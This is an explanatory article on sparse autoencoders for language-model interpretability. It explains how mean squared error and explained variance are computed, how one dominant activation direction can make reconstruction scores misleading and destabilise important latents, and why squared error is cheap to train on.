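# Mean squared error as a training loss and test of faithfulness for sparse autoencoders

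## What is a sparse autoencoder supposed to find?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those states into parts a person can understand. It rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing the larger network represents, such as Arabic script or legal language. Training mostly minimizes the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the original state and the rebuilt one. Researchers also treat a low error as evidence that the SAE describes the network faithfully. How good that evidence is depends on what they want the SAE to find.

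### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a vector of d numbers for each token, called the activation and written x (d is 512 in the small research model Pythia-70M). In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and later layers read from that sum. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. Most SAEs for large models are trained on activations from the residual stream.

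Inside a layer, where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate of an activation separately, the coordinates are called neurons. Some neurons track one recognisable thing, but many do not, which makes it hard to interpret an activation by looking at its coordinates one at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a single neuron in a one-layer language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

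In the residual stream there is even less reason to expect single coordinates to mean anything. Multiply the stream by any invertible matrix, put the inverse into the weights that read from it, and the model computes the same outputs with completely different coordinates. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore treat directions, which may point anywhere in the space, as the natural units. On their account an activation is a sum

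x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. For any one token nearly all the f's are zero. At the token "Canada", to take an example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, the sum might contain directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore store many more than d features if their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, because a later layer that reads along one direction also picks up some of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

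*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how activations can represent more features than they have dimensions, which works only if the features are rarely active together. Three features are represented by unit vectors in a plane, 120° apart, so each pair has a dot product of −½. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, the activation's dot products with the three vectors are t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative values to zero recovers all three feature strengths exactly. If all three features are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and the activation is the same as if none were active.

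Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements in training. They trained a toy model to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the model represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

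It is less certain how far this carries over to real language models, as Elhage and colleagues said at the time. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because they can arise without it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular features lie at 45° to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got polysemantic neurons. Superposition remains the leading explanation, and SAEs are designed on the assumption that it is correct.

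### The encoder and the decoder

If superposition is right, then finding the features means working backwards from x to a longer vector that is mostly zeros. An SAE does this in two steps:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset b_dec from the activation x, multiplies by a matrix W_enc, adds a bias b_enc, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The output z usually has many more entries than x. The decoder multiplies each nonzero entry of z by its own direction, a column of W_dec, then sums the results and adds b_dec back to get the reconstruction x̂. An entry of z together with its column is a latent, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and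 colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

The encoder is deliberately weak. Recovering a sparse vector exactly from a shorter one is NP-hard, but there are better approximate methods than a single matrix multiplication. Bricken and colleagues decided against them because a one-step encoder scales to billions of activations, and because a stronger method might recover features that the network itself could not use, since its layers are similarly simple. The second reason is plausible, though Shi and colleagues note that later proponents did not test it.

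SAE designs differ mainly in the activation function σ. ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest, so the training loss must include a penalty on the total size of the latents (the L1 penalty) to make the code sparse. TopK keeps the k largest values for each token and zeroes the others. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens can use more than k latents and others fewer. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, zeroes values below it and leaves values above it unchanged.

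The differences matter because a weak positive value is often noise. Suppose the encoder produces 3, 1.5, 0.2 and −1 for some token, and the 0.2 is noise. ReLU leaves three latents active. A ReLU encoder can remove the third only by lowering that latent's bias, which also makes the latent too small on the tokens where it belongs. A JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.2 without shrinking the latent's larger values. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) make this argument for JumpReLU in *Jumping Ahead*. TopK with k = 2 also keeps only the 3 and the 1.5, but it would keep two latents even for a token that needed one.

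The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token. In one setting Bussmann and colleagues tested, L0 was 32 in a dictionary of 12,288 latents, so about 0.26% of them were active on average. The number can vary widely between tokens. A BatchTopK SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

Early papers used "features" for both the SAE's units and whatever the language model represents. Sharing the word makes it easy to assume that a unit matches something the model represents, which has to be shown. Lieberum and colleagues separated the two, and later work has largely followed them in calling a part of the SAE a "latent" and a variable the model itself represents or uses a "feature". "Feature" in this sense still has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three (any function of the input, any property humans can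 understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron) and leaned toward the third without committing to it.

### From images to language models

The method is older than language models. In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for sets of small patterns that could rebuild patches of natural photographs, using only a few patterns for each patch. The patterns they found looked like edges. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) traces sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty to 2011 and the TopK version to 2014. Both were trained directly on images and also found edges.

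A 2021 study applied sparse dictionary learning to a language model's residual stream, and Lee Sharkey and colleagues then tried sparse autoencoders on toy data. Two papers in autumn 2023 made sparse autoencoders popular for language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied mainly residual streams. Its latents scored higher than neurons and several other decompositions on an automated interpretability test, although the advantage nearly vanished in the last layer. Bricken and colleagues examined individual latents more closely. One fired mostly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. When they removed the latent's contribution from the layer's activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters.

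SAEs have since been applied to much larger models, but some results have been disappointing. Peng and colleagues describe two large evaluations from 2025 in which simple baselines beat SAEs at detecting or steering towards concepts chosen in advance. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then said it would give SAE research a lower priority. Google still released the Gemma Scope 2 suite in 2025. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Peng and colleagues argue that the strength of SAEs is discovering concepts nobody thought to specify, such as what a model represents while it adds two numbers. Researchers also have the least to check the latents against when they use SAEs this way.

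### The inference, and why it needs a stand-in

Cunningham and colleagues state the reasoning behind all this work. If each activation is a sparse sum of feature directions, then a set of directions that can rebuild every activation from a few of its members may well be the set of features. The few latents that rebuild an activation would then be the parts the model uses.

Cunningham and colleagues support this step by citing a theoretical result and experiments on synthetic data in which reconstruction with an L1 penalty recovers the directions that generated the data. Such results require conditions on how sparse the features are and how they are distributed, and nobody knows whether a language model meets them. The premise could also fail. Shi and colleagues discuss representations of days and months that seem to lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane, which no single direction can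 capture, although that reading is contested. Bricken and colleagues also worried that, because an SAE is trained only on activations, its latents could reflect regularities in the text that the network never uses.

Researchers could check an SAE directly by comparing its latents with the model's features, but nobody has a list of a real language model's features. They can instead build synthetic data from features they choose (ground-truth features) and see whether an SAE finds them. Success shows only that the method can work on that kind of data.

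Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that could serve as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. They tried a measure of total information, but it did not track how interpretable the latents seemed. They eventually combined reconstruction error with manual inspection, statistics on how often latents fire, and toy models. A year later, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the field still had no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. Squared error became the default in part because it can be computed without labels, a theory of what a feature is, or a human judge.

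### Three meanings of "faithful"

Rajamanoharan and colleagues call a decomposition faithful when the gap between the activation and its reconstruction is small. Shi and colleagues rank claims on a six-level scale and use the word only for the top level, where an account of the network correctly predicts what happens under changes it was not fitted to. Because the word is used so loosely, readers can easily mistake a result about one kind of faithfulness for a result about another. Three kinds matter for judging squared error.

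Activation fidelity means that the reconstruction is close to the activation in squared distance. This is what the training loss measures.

Behavioural fidelity means that the model's predictions stay nearly the same when researchers splice in the reconstruction, replacing x with x̂ and running the rest of the model. Activation fidelity does not guarantee it. For example, an activation might have two coordinates. The first is either 100 or −100, and no later layer reads it. The second is 1 when the subject of the sentence is singular and −1 when it is plural, and later layers use it to choose between "is" and "are". An SAE that copies the first coordinate and always outputs 0 for the second has a squared error of 1, against an average squared length of 10,001. By that measure it captures 99.99% of the activation, but the spliced model can no longer make verbs agree with their subjects. An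 SAE that copies the second coordinate and outputs 0 for the first has a squared error of 10,000 but changes no predictions.

Feature recovery means that the latents match the features the model uses, one to one. Perfect scores on the other two do not guarantee this. Suppose a model represents red, blue, square and circle as four separate directions, each at a fixed strength, and every input has one colour and one shape. An SAE with four latents could use one for each combination: red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. It would reconstruct every activation exactly, so splicing would change nothing. It would also look sparser than the correct dictionary, with one active latent per input instead of two, but it would have no latent for red. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with a separate latent for every possible activation, which reconstructs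 perfectly with one latent active at a time but reveals no structure.

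## How is reconstruction error computed, and what can a high score hide?

Papers report how closely reconstructions match the original activations, using several measures that look alike but whose values can differ by factors of hundreds. All of these measures start by subtracting the reconstruction from the original activation.

### From one token to a batch

Take an activation with four coordinates, x = (3, −1, 2, 0), and a reconstruction x̂ = (2.5, −1, 1, 0.5). Subtracting x̂ from x leaves the SAE error, (0.5, 0, 1, −0.5). Squaring its entries and adding them up gives the squared error for this token:

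‖x − x̂‖² = 0.25 + 0 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.5

Suppose a second token has the activation (0, 2, −1, 1) and the reconstruction (0, 1.5, −1, 0.5). Its squared error is 0.5, so the average over the two tokens is 1.0. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives the loss this way, summing over coordinates and averaging over tokens.

Other papers also divide by the number of coordinates, which in this example turns 1.0 into 0.25. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) reports the error this way. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) keeps the sum but halves it. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 coordinates, so the summed error is 768 times the averaged one. An "MSE of 0.3" therefore means little unless the reader knows which convention the paper uses.

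Multiplying the error by a constant doesn't change which reconstruction has the lowest error, but it does matter when the loss also contains a sparsity penalty with a coefficient λ. If one team sums the error over 768 coordinates and another averages it, and both sum the penalty over latents, the same λ is 768 times as strong for the second team. The penalty can also be averaged. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies an SAE to an image model, averages it over 8,192 latents, so its λ would be far too large for a loss that sums over them.

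### Centring and rescaling

Multiplying every activation by 10 increases the squared error of an equally good reconstruction by a factor of 100 but an L1 penalty by only a factor of 10, so the same λ enforces less sparsity. This matters in practice because activations differ in size between layers and models. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* plots the lengths of residual-stream activations in GPT-2 small and finds that their mean and spread change with the layer. Raw errors from different layers are therefore on different scales.

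Anthropic multiplies the whole dataset by one constant, chosen so that the average activation has length √d. This is meant to make a given λ mean the same thing for transformers of different sizes. The constant is the same for every token, so an activation 100 times longer than another stays 100 times longer.

Gao et al. and Chaudhry et al. rescale each token's activation to length 1, which changes how much each token counts toward the average error as well as the error's unit. Suppose one activation has length 1,000, another has length 10, and the SAE's reconstruction of each is off by 10% of its length. The squared errors are 10,000 and 1, so the long activation accounts for nearly all of the average. After rescaling, both errors are 0.01 and the two tokens count equally.

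"Centring" can also mean two different operations. The aircraft study subtracts the average training activation from every activation. Adding that average back to the reconstruction leaves the difference between x and x̂ unchanged, so this centring doesn't affect how the error is measured. Gao and colleagues instead subtract from each activation the average of its own coordinates. The coordinates of (3, −1, 2, 0) average 1, so the result is (2, −2, 1, −1), and rescaling to length 1 gives roughly (0.63, −0.63, 0.32, −0.32). The subtraction removes the part of the activation along the direction (1, 1, 1, 1), so differences between tokens along that direction no longer count towards the error.

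### Scores relative to a baseline

To get a number without units, researchers divide the error by the error of a trivial method that ignores the token and always predicts the mean activation x̄:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

This is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Gao and colleagues call it normalised MSE, and explained variance is 1 − FVU. In the two-token batch above, the mean activation is (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and each token is at a squared distance of 7 from it. The FVU is 1/7, so the explained variance is about 86%. Rescaling all the activations by one constant, or averaging over coordinates instead of summing, changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the score stays the same.

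An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than the constant, and an FVU above 1 means it does worse.

Implementations still differ, and one mistake is to divide by the average of ‖x‖² without first subtracting the mean from x. Suppose the activations are (100, 1) and (100, −1), and an SAE outputs (100, 0) every time. The SAE has learned only the mean, so its FVU is 1. Without the subtraction, the ratio is 1/10,001 and the SAE seems to explain 99.99% of the variance.

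Evaluation code also differs in whether it averages before dividing or computes the ratio for each token and then averages the ratios. Suppose one token lies at a squared distance of 100 from the mean and has an error of 1, while another lies at a squared distance of 1 and has an error of 0.5. Dividing the averages gives an FVU of 1.5/101, about 1.5%. Averaging the ratios gives 25.5%, because the token near the mean now counts as much as the distant one. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, a reader who tried to reproduce StefanHex's results for Pythia activations reached only 60% explained variance. Most of the discrepancy came from mixing the two orders of division, and the missing mean that the reader suspected mattered little. For the SAEs in that discussion, the two versions were roughly proportional, but the ratio between them varied with the layer. Either version can rank SAEs on one layer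 as long as everyone uses the same one.

Some papers also report the cosine similarity between x and x̂, averaged over tokens, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths. If an SAE returns every activation at half its proper length, the cosine similarity is 1, although the squared error is a quarter of the activation's squared length. Cosine similarity therefore can't detect the shrinkage caused by an L1 penalty when all latents shrink by the same factor. The relative error, ‖x − x̂‖ ÷ ‖x‖, does detect it. This ratio is not squared, so a relative error of 0.2 corresponds to an explained variance of 96% when every activation has the same length and the mean is zero.

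| Measure | Formula for one token or a batch | Comparisons it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Summed squared error | ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over tokens | SAEs on the same activations with the same preprocessing |
| Per-coordinate error | summed error ÷ d | The same, after checking that both papers divide by d |
| FVU, normalised MSE, explained variance | error ÷ error of predicting the mean | SAEs in different units; across layers or models, only how far each improves on its own baseline |
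| Cosine similarity | x·x̂ ÷ (‖x‖‖x̂‖) | How well directions match, whatever the lengths |
| Relative error | ‖x − x̂‖ ÷ ‖x‖ | Typical miss per token, with short and long activations counting equally |

None of these measures makes a comparison fair when the SAEs differ in sparsity or number of latents. In Anthropic's runs on the residual stream of a four-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut L0 from about 82 to 9 and raised the normalised MSE from 9.5% to 25.5%. The error rose because fewer latents were active on each token. Gao and colleagues argue that a larger dictionary puts a looser limit on the information that can pass through it, so a lower error is easier to reach and is weaker evidence of better latents.

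Matching L0 also takes some care. Anthropic describes cases where training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

### Directions count in proportion to their variance

The total squared error does not depend on which perpendicular axes are used to measure it. A convenient choice is the principal components. The first, PC1, is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance perpendicular to those before it. Along these axes the score splits into a weighted average:

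FVU = w₁FVU₁ + w₂FVU₂ + w₃FVU₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the share of the total variance that lies along component i, and FVUᵢ is the fraction of that component's variance that the SAE fails to explain. Losing component i completely adds only wᵢ to the total FVU, which is why the SAE that lost the singular–plural coordinate in the earlier example still scored 99.99%.

An SAE can have a high explained variance even if it loses one coordinate of the activations entirely. For example, the activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) have mean (0, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 100 + 1 = 101 from it. If an SAE rebuilds the first coordinate exactly and always sets the second to 0, its squared error is 1 on every token, so its explained variance is 100/101, or about 99%. Its cosine similarity is also high, at 10/√101, or about 0.995.

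Another SAE might copy the second coordinate exactly but output 9 or −9 for the first instead of 10 or −10. Its squared error is also 1 and its explained variance is also 99%, even though it only slightly underestimates a large quantity, while the previous SAE erased a small one. Dividing the first coordinate by 10 before training would give both coordinates a variance of 1, and erasing the second would then lower the explained variance to 50%.

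The SAE in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* explained 99.78% of the variance on test images, and the paper takes this to indicate that the latents preserve most of the information in the activations. That may be true, but variance measures size rather than information, so the conclusion depends on how the variance is distributed across directions. If one direction held 99.5% of the variance and the SAE reconstructed it perfectly, the missing 0.22% would be 44% of the variance in all the other directions.

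Whitening, a standard way to equalise the directions, rotates activations to their principal components and divides each by its standard deviation. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs with and without it on one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Whitening lowered average explained variance from 0.81 to 0.77 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.84 to 0.79 for TopK SAEs. But it made single latents better at detecting known concepts, raising accuracy on 35 yes-or-no tasks from about 76% to 81% for ReLU and from 75% to 81% for TopK. Scores on two further tests, which measure whether removing latents affects only the intended concept, improved for the ReLU SAEs but showed no significant change for TopK.

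So a lower reconstruction score coincided with more useful latents on at least one test. Whitening changed the encoder's input and the space in which the sparsity rule applies, but Sarawatula and Klindt undo it before computing the loss, so the experiment does not test an error that weights all directions equally. They also warn that some low-variance directions may be noise, which an SAE should ignore.

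### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

In many language models the imbalance is larger than in the (10, 1) example. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examined ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and found that up to 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer lay along PC1.

The cause is massive activations. On a few tokens, often the first in a text, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values far larger than usual. Early layers write these values, and later layers use them to create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive attention from the rest of the text largely regardless of their meaning. Because variance is computed from squared deviations, these few tokens dominate it.

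Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each had four times as many latents as the activation had coordinates, and used at most 64 per token. To see how much a standard score depended on PC1, they split the error in two. Write e for the SAE error, e₁ for its part along PC1 and e₂ for the rest. These parts are perpendicular, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖e‖² = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²

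The variance of the activations splits in the same way, with a share w₁ along PC1 and 1 − w₁ elsewhere. Dividing each error by its own share of the variance gives

FVU_total = w₁ × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU_content

where FVU_content is the fraction of variance outside PC1 that the SAE fails to explain. In these SAEs, the error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term leaves FVU_total ≈ (1 − w₁) × FVU_content, or

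FVU_content ÷ FVU_total ≈ 1 ÷ (1 − w₁)

In the four-point example, w₁ is 100/101, so the factor is 101. Multiplying the total FVU of 1/101 by 101 gives 1, which is correct because the reconstruction loses all the variance outside the first coordinate. Delisle and Tan found that the approximation was accurate to within 0.2% for the trained SAEs.

The table gives their results on held-out text for nine of the models.

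| Model | Variance along PC1 | Explained variance | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 28.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 99.0% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 98.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% |
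| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% |

The Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs have the highest explained variance in the table but the worst reconstruction outside the first principal component (PC1). Their unexplained fraction outside PC1 is about 890 times the unexplained fraction a standard report would give. The Gemma-2-9B SAEs have the lowest explained variance but rank in the middle when PC1 is excluded. Differences in explained variance between these models mostly reflect how dominant PC1 is in each.

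The SAEs missed a third of the variance outside PC1, which is a lot, but they did learn something beyond that component. On the Qwen activations, ordinary principal component analysis with 64 components beyond PC1 left 59% of the remaining variance unexplained. Choosing the best 64 components separately for each token left 47%, and the SAE left 32% on the same data.

PC1 matters for the model's predictions. When Delisle and Tan replaced every token's PC1 value with the overall average, Qwen's next-token prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44, so an SAE that failed to reconstruct PC1 would badly damage the model's performance. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, however, replacing each token's PC1 value with the average for its position in the text caused almost no increase in loss. In those two models, PC1 is necessary but seems to carry little information about the particular text, which is what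 most people want an SAE to describe.

Some of the part labeled "content" could be noise. FVU_content also still weights the remaining directions by their variance, though the imbalance among them is much milder, at least in the one model whose figures are easy to compare. In the middle layer of Pythia-160M, the second component holds 0.7% of all variance, or about 9% of what remains after removing PC1.

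### Why the most important latents failed to recur

A dominant direction also affects which latents the SAE learns. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs for each model, usually five, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They ranked latents by importance, meaning how much the model's prediction loss rises when they set a latent to zero in the spliced reconstruction. A latent counted as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the latent's own.

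One would expect the most important latents to recur most reliably. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Qwen-2.5-7B and three of the Pythia models gave similar results, with 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 unmatched. (Runs also differ in their ordinary latents, as the random comparison shows.)

The explanation is geometric. Suppose the SAE has to rebuild 100v, where v is a unit vector along PC1. One latent pointing along v can do it with a value of 100. So can two latents tilted 60° to either side:

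d₊ = 0.5v + 0.87u

d₋ = 0.5v − 0.87u

where u is any unit vector perpendicular to v. If both have a value of 100, the u parts cancel and the sum is 100v. Other tilts work with other values, and in a space of thousands of dimensions there are endless choices of u. All of them have zero squared error, and TopK charges nothing for larger values as long as the number of active latents stays within k. Each training run can therefore settle on a different set.

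Delisle and Tan call these partly aligned latents "tiles". Each model had 38 to 106 of them, about 1% of the latents that ever fired, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recurred across runs.

The same geometry explains why tiles look important. Removing d₋ from the example changes the reconstruction to 50v + 87u. This loses half of the PC1 value and adds a large u part that was not in the activation. The u part accounts for 7,500 of the total squared error of 10,000. To test whether this broken cancellation caused the rise in loss, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each latent's contribution that lay outside PC1, leaving the PC1 reconstruction intact. In four models, this still produced 88% to 100% of the average rise in loss from removing the whole latent. These latents therefore rank highly mostly because removing one breaks the cancellation, so their ranking is little evidence of whether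 they represent anything.

Some of the effect comes from setting latents to zero. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced a latent's positive values with positive values it had taken elsewhere, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred. In Pythia-1.4B only 27.5% did, so changing the method did not remove the problem in every model.

They tested the geometric explanation by adding a small L1 penalty to TopK training. The tilted pair needs values totalling 200 to rebuild what a single aligned latent rebuilds with 100, so the penalty pushes training towards aligned latents. In GPT-2, sharing among the top 50 latents rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 went from 64.0 to 63.5 and the unexplained fraction outside PC1 from 13.94% to 13.87%. The two sets of SAEs had nearly the same error and sparsity, but differed greatly in whether their most important latents could be found again. SAEs trained with ReLU and an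 L1 penalty from the start shared 95% to 100% of their top 50 in every model tested.

### Removing the component before training

As a remedy, Delisle and Tan propose a method they call bypass, in which the SAE does not have to reconstruct PC1. They compute the PC1 direction from the training activations, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on what is left. At evaluation, they add the original component back to the SAE's output and pass the sum to the language model.

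In the models where important latents had recurred less often than average, bypass raised top-50 sharing from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also improved reconstruction outside PC1, reducing the unexplained fraction by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8–4.9% for the others. Splicing the Qwen SAE into the model raised prediction loss by 0.115 without bypass and 0.065 with it, a 44% smaller increase.

Part of the improvement probably comes from freeing latents for other uses. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1. Bypass carries the PC1 value as a 65th number, which gives it an unfair advantage. Delisle and Tan tested how much this mattered by cutting the SAE to 63 latents. Qwen kept 99.4% of its gain, and the three other models they tested kept 68% to 80%.

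For an existing SAE, one suggestion is to exclude from the importance ranking any latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. This excludes fewer than 4% of the active latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recur. Changing the ranking does not affect the reconstruction.

Neither remedy made the dictionary as a whole much more stable. Between 44% and 68% of all active latents recurred with bypass, about the same as without it. Bypass also didn't make the latents much better for classifying text. Average accuracy on four tasks, using 20 latents, changed by less than one percentage point in every model. In an automated test, bypass made written descriptions better at predicting when the top latents fire in GPT-2, Qwen and three Pythia models, but worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

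### Where the effect is small

A headline score overstates reconstruction more for some models, layers, preprocessing methods and tokens than for others. The two Gemma-2 models have the least dominant first principal components of the ten models, and 87% and 92% of their top 50 latents recurred without any correction. In Pythia-1.4B, the problem disappears at the final layer, where the first principal component accounts for only 11% of the variance.

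Many published SAEs avoid most of this problem through preprocessing. Delisle and Tan divided the unexplained fraction outside PC1 by the total unexplained fraction for several public collections. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, so the usual score was nearly right. For Gemma Scope 2 it was 2.1. The ratio can depend heavily on normalisation. For one of the OpenAI SAEs, it was 1.03 on activations rescaled to length 1, as in its training, but 10.9 on GPT-2's original activations.

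Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Qwen models, had a median ratio of 98.8 on all tokens. Its developers had excluded extremely long activations from training. In the early and middle layers tested, leaving out a similar group, about 0.8% of tokens, lowered the ratio to about 1.03. One early-layer SAE had a total FVU of 1.02 on all tokens, which is worse than predicting the mean, but 0.24 without the long activations. Both numbers are correct, but only the second is limited to the kind of tokens the SAE was trained on.

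Whitening, another option, can reduce content error while increasing total error. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it cut the error outside PC1 by 39.4%, slightly more than the 37.6% from bypass with the same number of coefficients, but raised the total error to 2.4 times its standard value. Someone choosing between the SAEs by explained variance would therefore have rejected the whitened one.

The first token is often responsible for the large share of variance along the first principal component (PC1). Leaving it out lowers that share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. But the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B and about 92% in Pythia-1.4B, where other tokens also have massive activations.

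First tokens also make the score depend on how the evaluator splits the text, because they make up a larger share of shorter passages. Delisle and Tan found that one public SAE for Pythia-160M explained 97.6% of the variance on passages of 128 tokens, but 88.1% on joined text in passages of 2,049 tokens. Its reconstruction outside PC1 was slightly better on the longer passages, where the unexplained fraction fell from 19.4% to 17.8%.

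## Why is squared error cheap and easy to train on?

Squared error remains the standard training loss for SAEs, even though it can hide many flaws in a reconstruction, largely because it takes little compute. The loss compares an activation with its reconstruction, so once researchers have collected the activations, they can train the SAE without running the language model.

### The gradients

Gradient descent works out how the loss changes with each of the SAE's parameters, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. For one token the loss is L = ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Its derivative with respect to the reconstruction is

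∂L/∂x̂ = 2(x̂ − x)

The chain rule then gives the gradients for the decoder and the code:

∂L/∂W_dec = 2(x̂ − x)zᵀ

∂L/∂z = 2W_decᵀ(x̂ − x)

The gradient for a latent's decoder direction is 2(x̂ − x) multiplied by the latent's value, and the gradient for the latent's value is the dot product of its decoder direction with 2(x̂ − x).

For example, suppose the activation is x = (3, 2), b_dec is zero, and the SAE has one active latent, with direction (1, 0) and value 2. The reconstruction is then (2, 0), the squared error is 1 + 4 = 5, and the gradient for the reconstruction, 2(x̂ − x), is (−2, −4). The gradient for the direction is (−4, −8), so a gradient descent step with learning rate 0.01 changes the direction from (1, 0) to (1.04, 0.08), which tilts it towards x. The gradient for the value is −2, so raising the value by 0.1 should lower the error by about 0.2. The actual drop is 0.19, from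 5 to 4.81.

The gradient reaches the encoder through the activation function σ. Where σ outputs zero, its slope is also zero, so only active latents pass the gradient back. Even if this SAE had 16,000 latents, the token would update the direction and encoder weights of only the one active latent.

The encoder's first multiplication has to cover every latent to find out which are active, but the later steps can skip the inactive ones, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU code that does this and estimated a theoretical reduction in compute of up to six times.

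Squared error also makes the decoder easy to fit when the codes are held fixed, because the problem is then ordinary least-squares regression, in which every local minimum is a global minimum. Training the encoder and decoder together is harder because the codes change as the encoder learns.

One drawback is that a latent that stops firing also stops learning. In some of Gao and colleagues' runs, up to 90% of latents died this way. They addressed this by adding a second squared error that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed, which takes about 10% more compute. They also initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. With both changes, only 7% of latents were dead in their 16-million-latent SAE.

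SAEs also learn rare features slowly. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that the average decoder gradient for an isolated feature is proportional to how often the feature is active. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, where each feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, the slowest part takes at least 16,384 times as long as the fastest to remove the same fraction of its error under plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimiser most SAE developers use, rescales the updates and narrows the gap, but in a simplified analysis the ratio is still at least 128.

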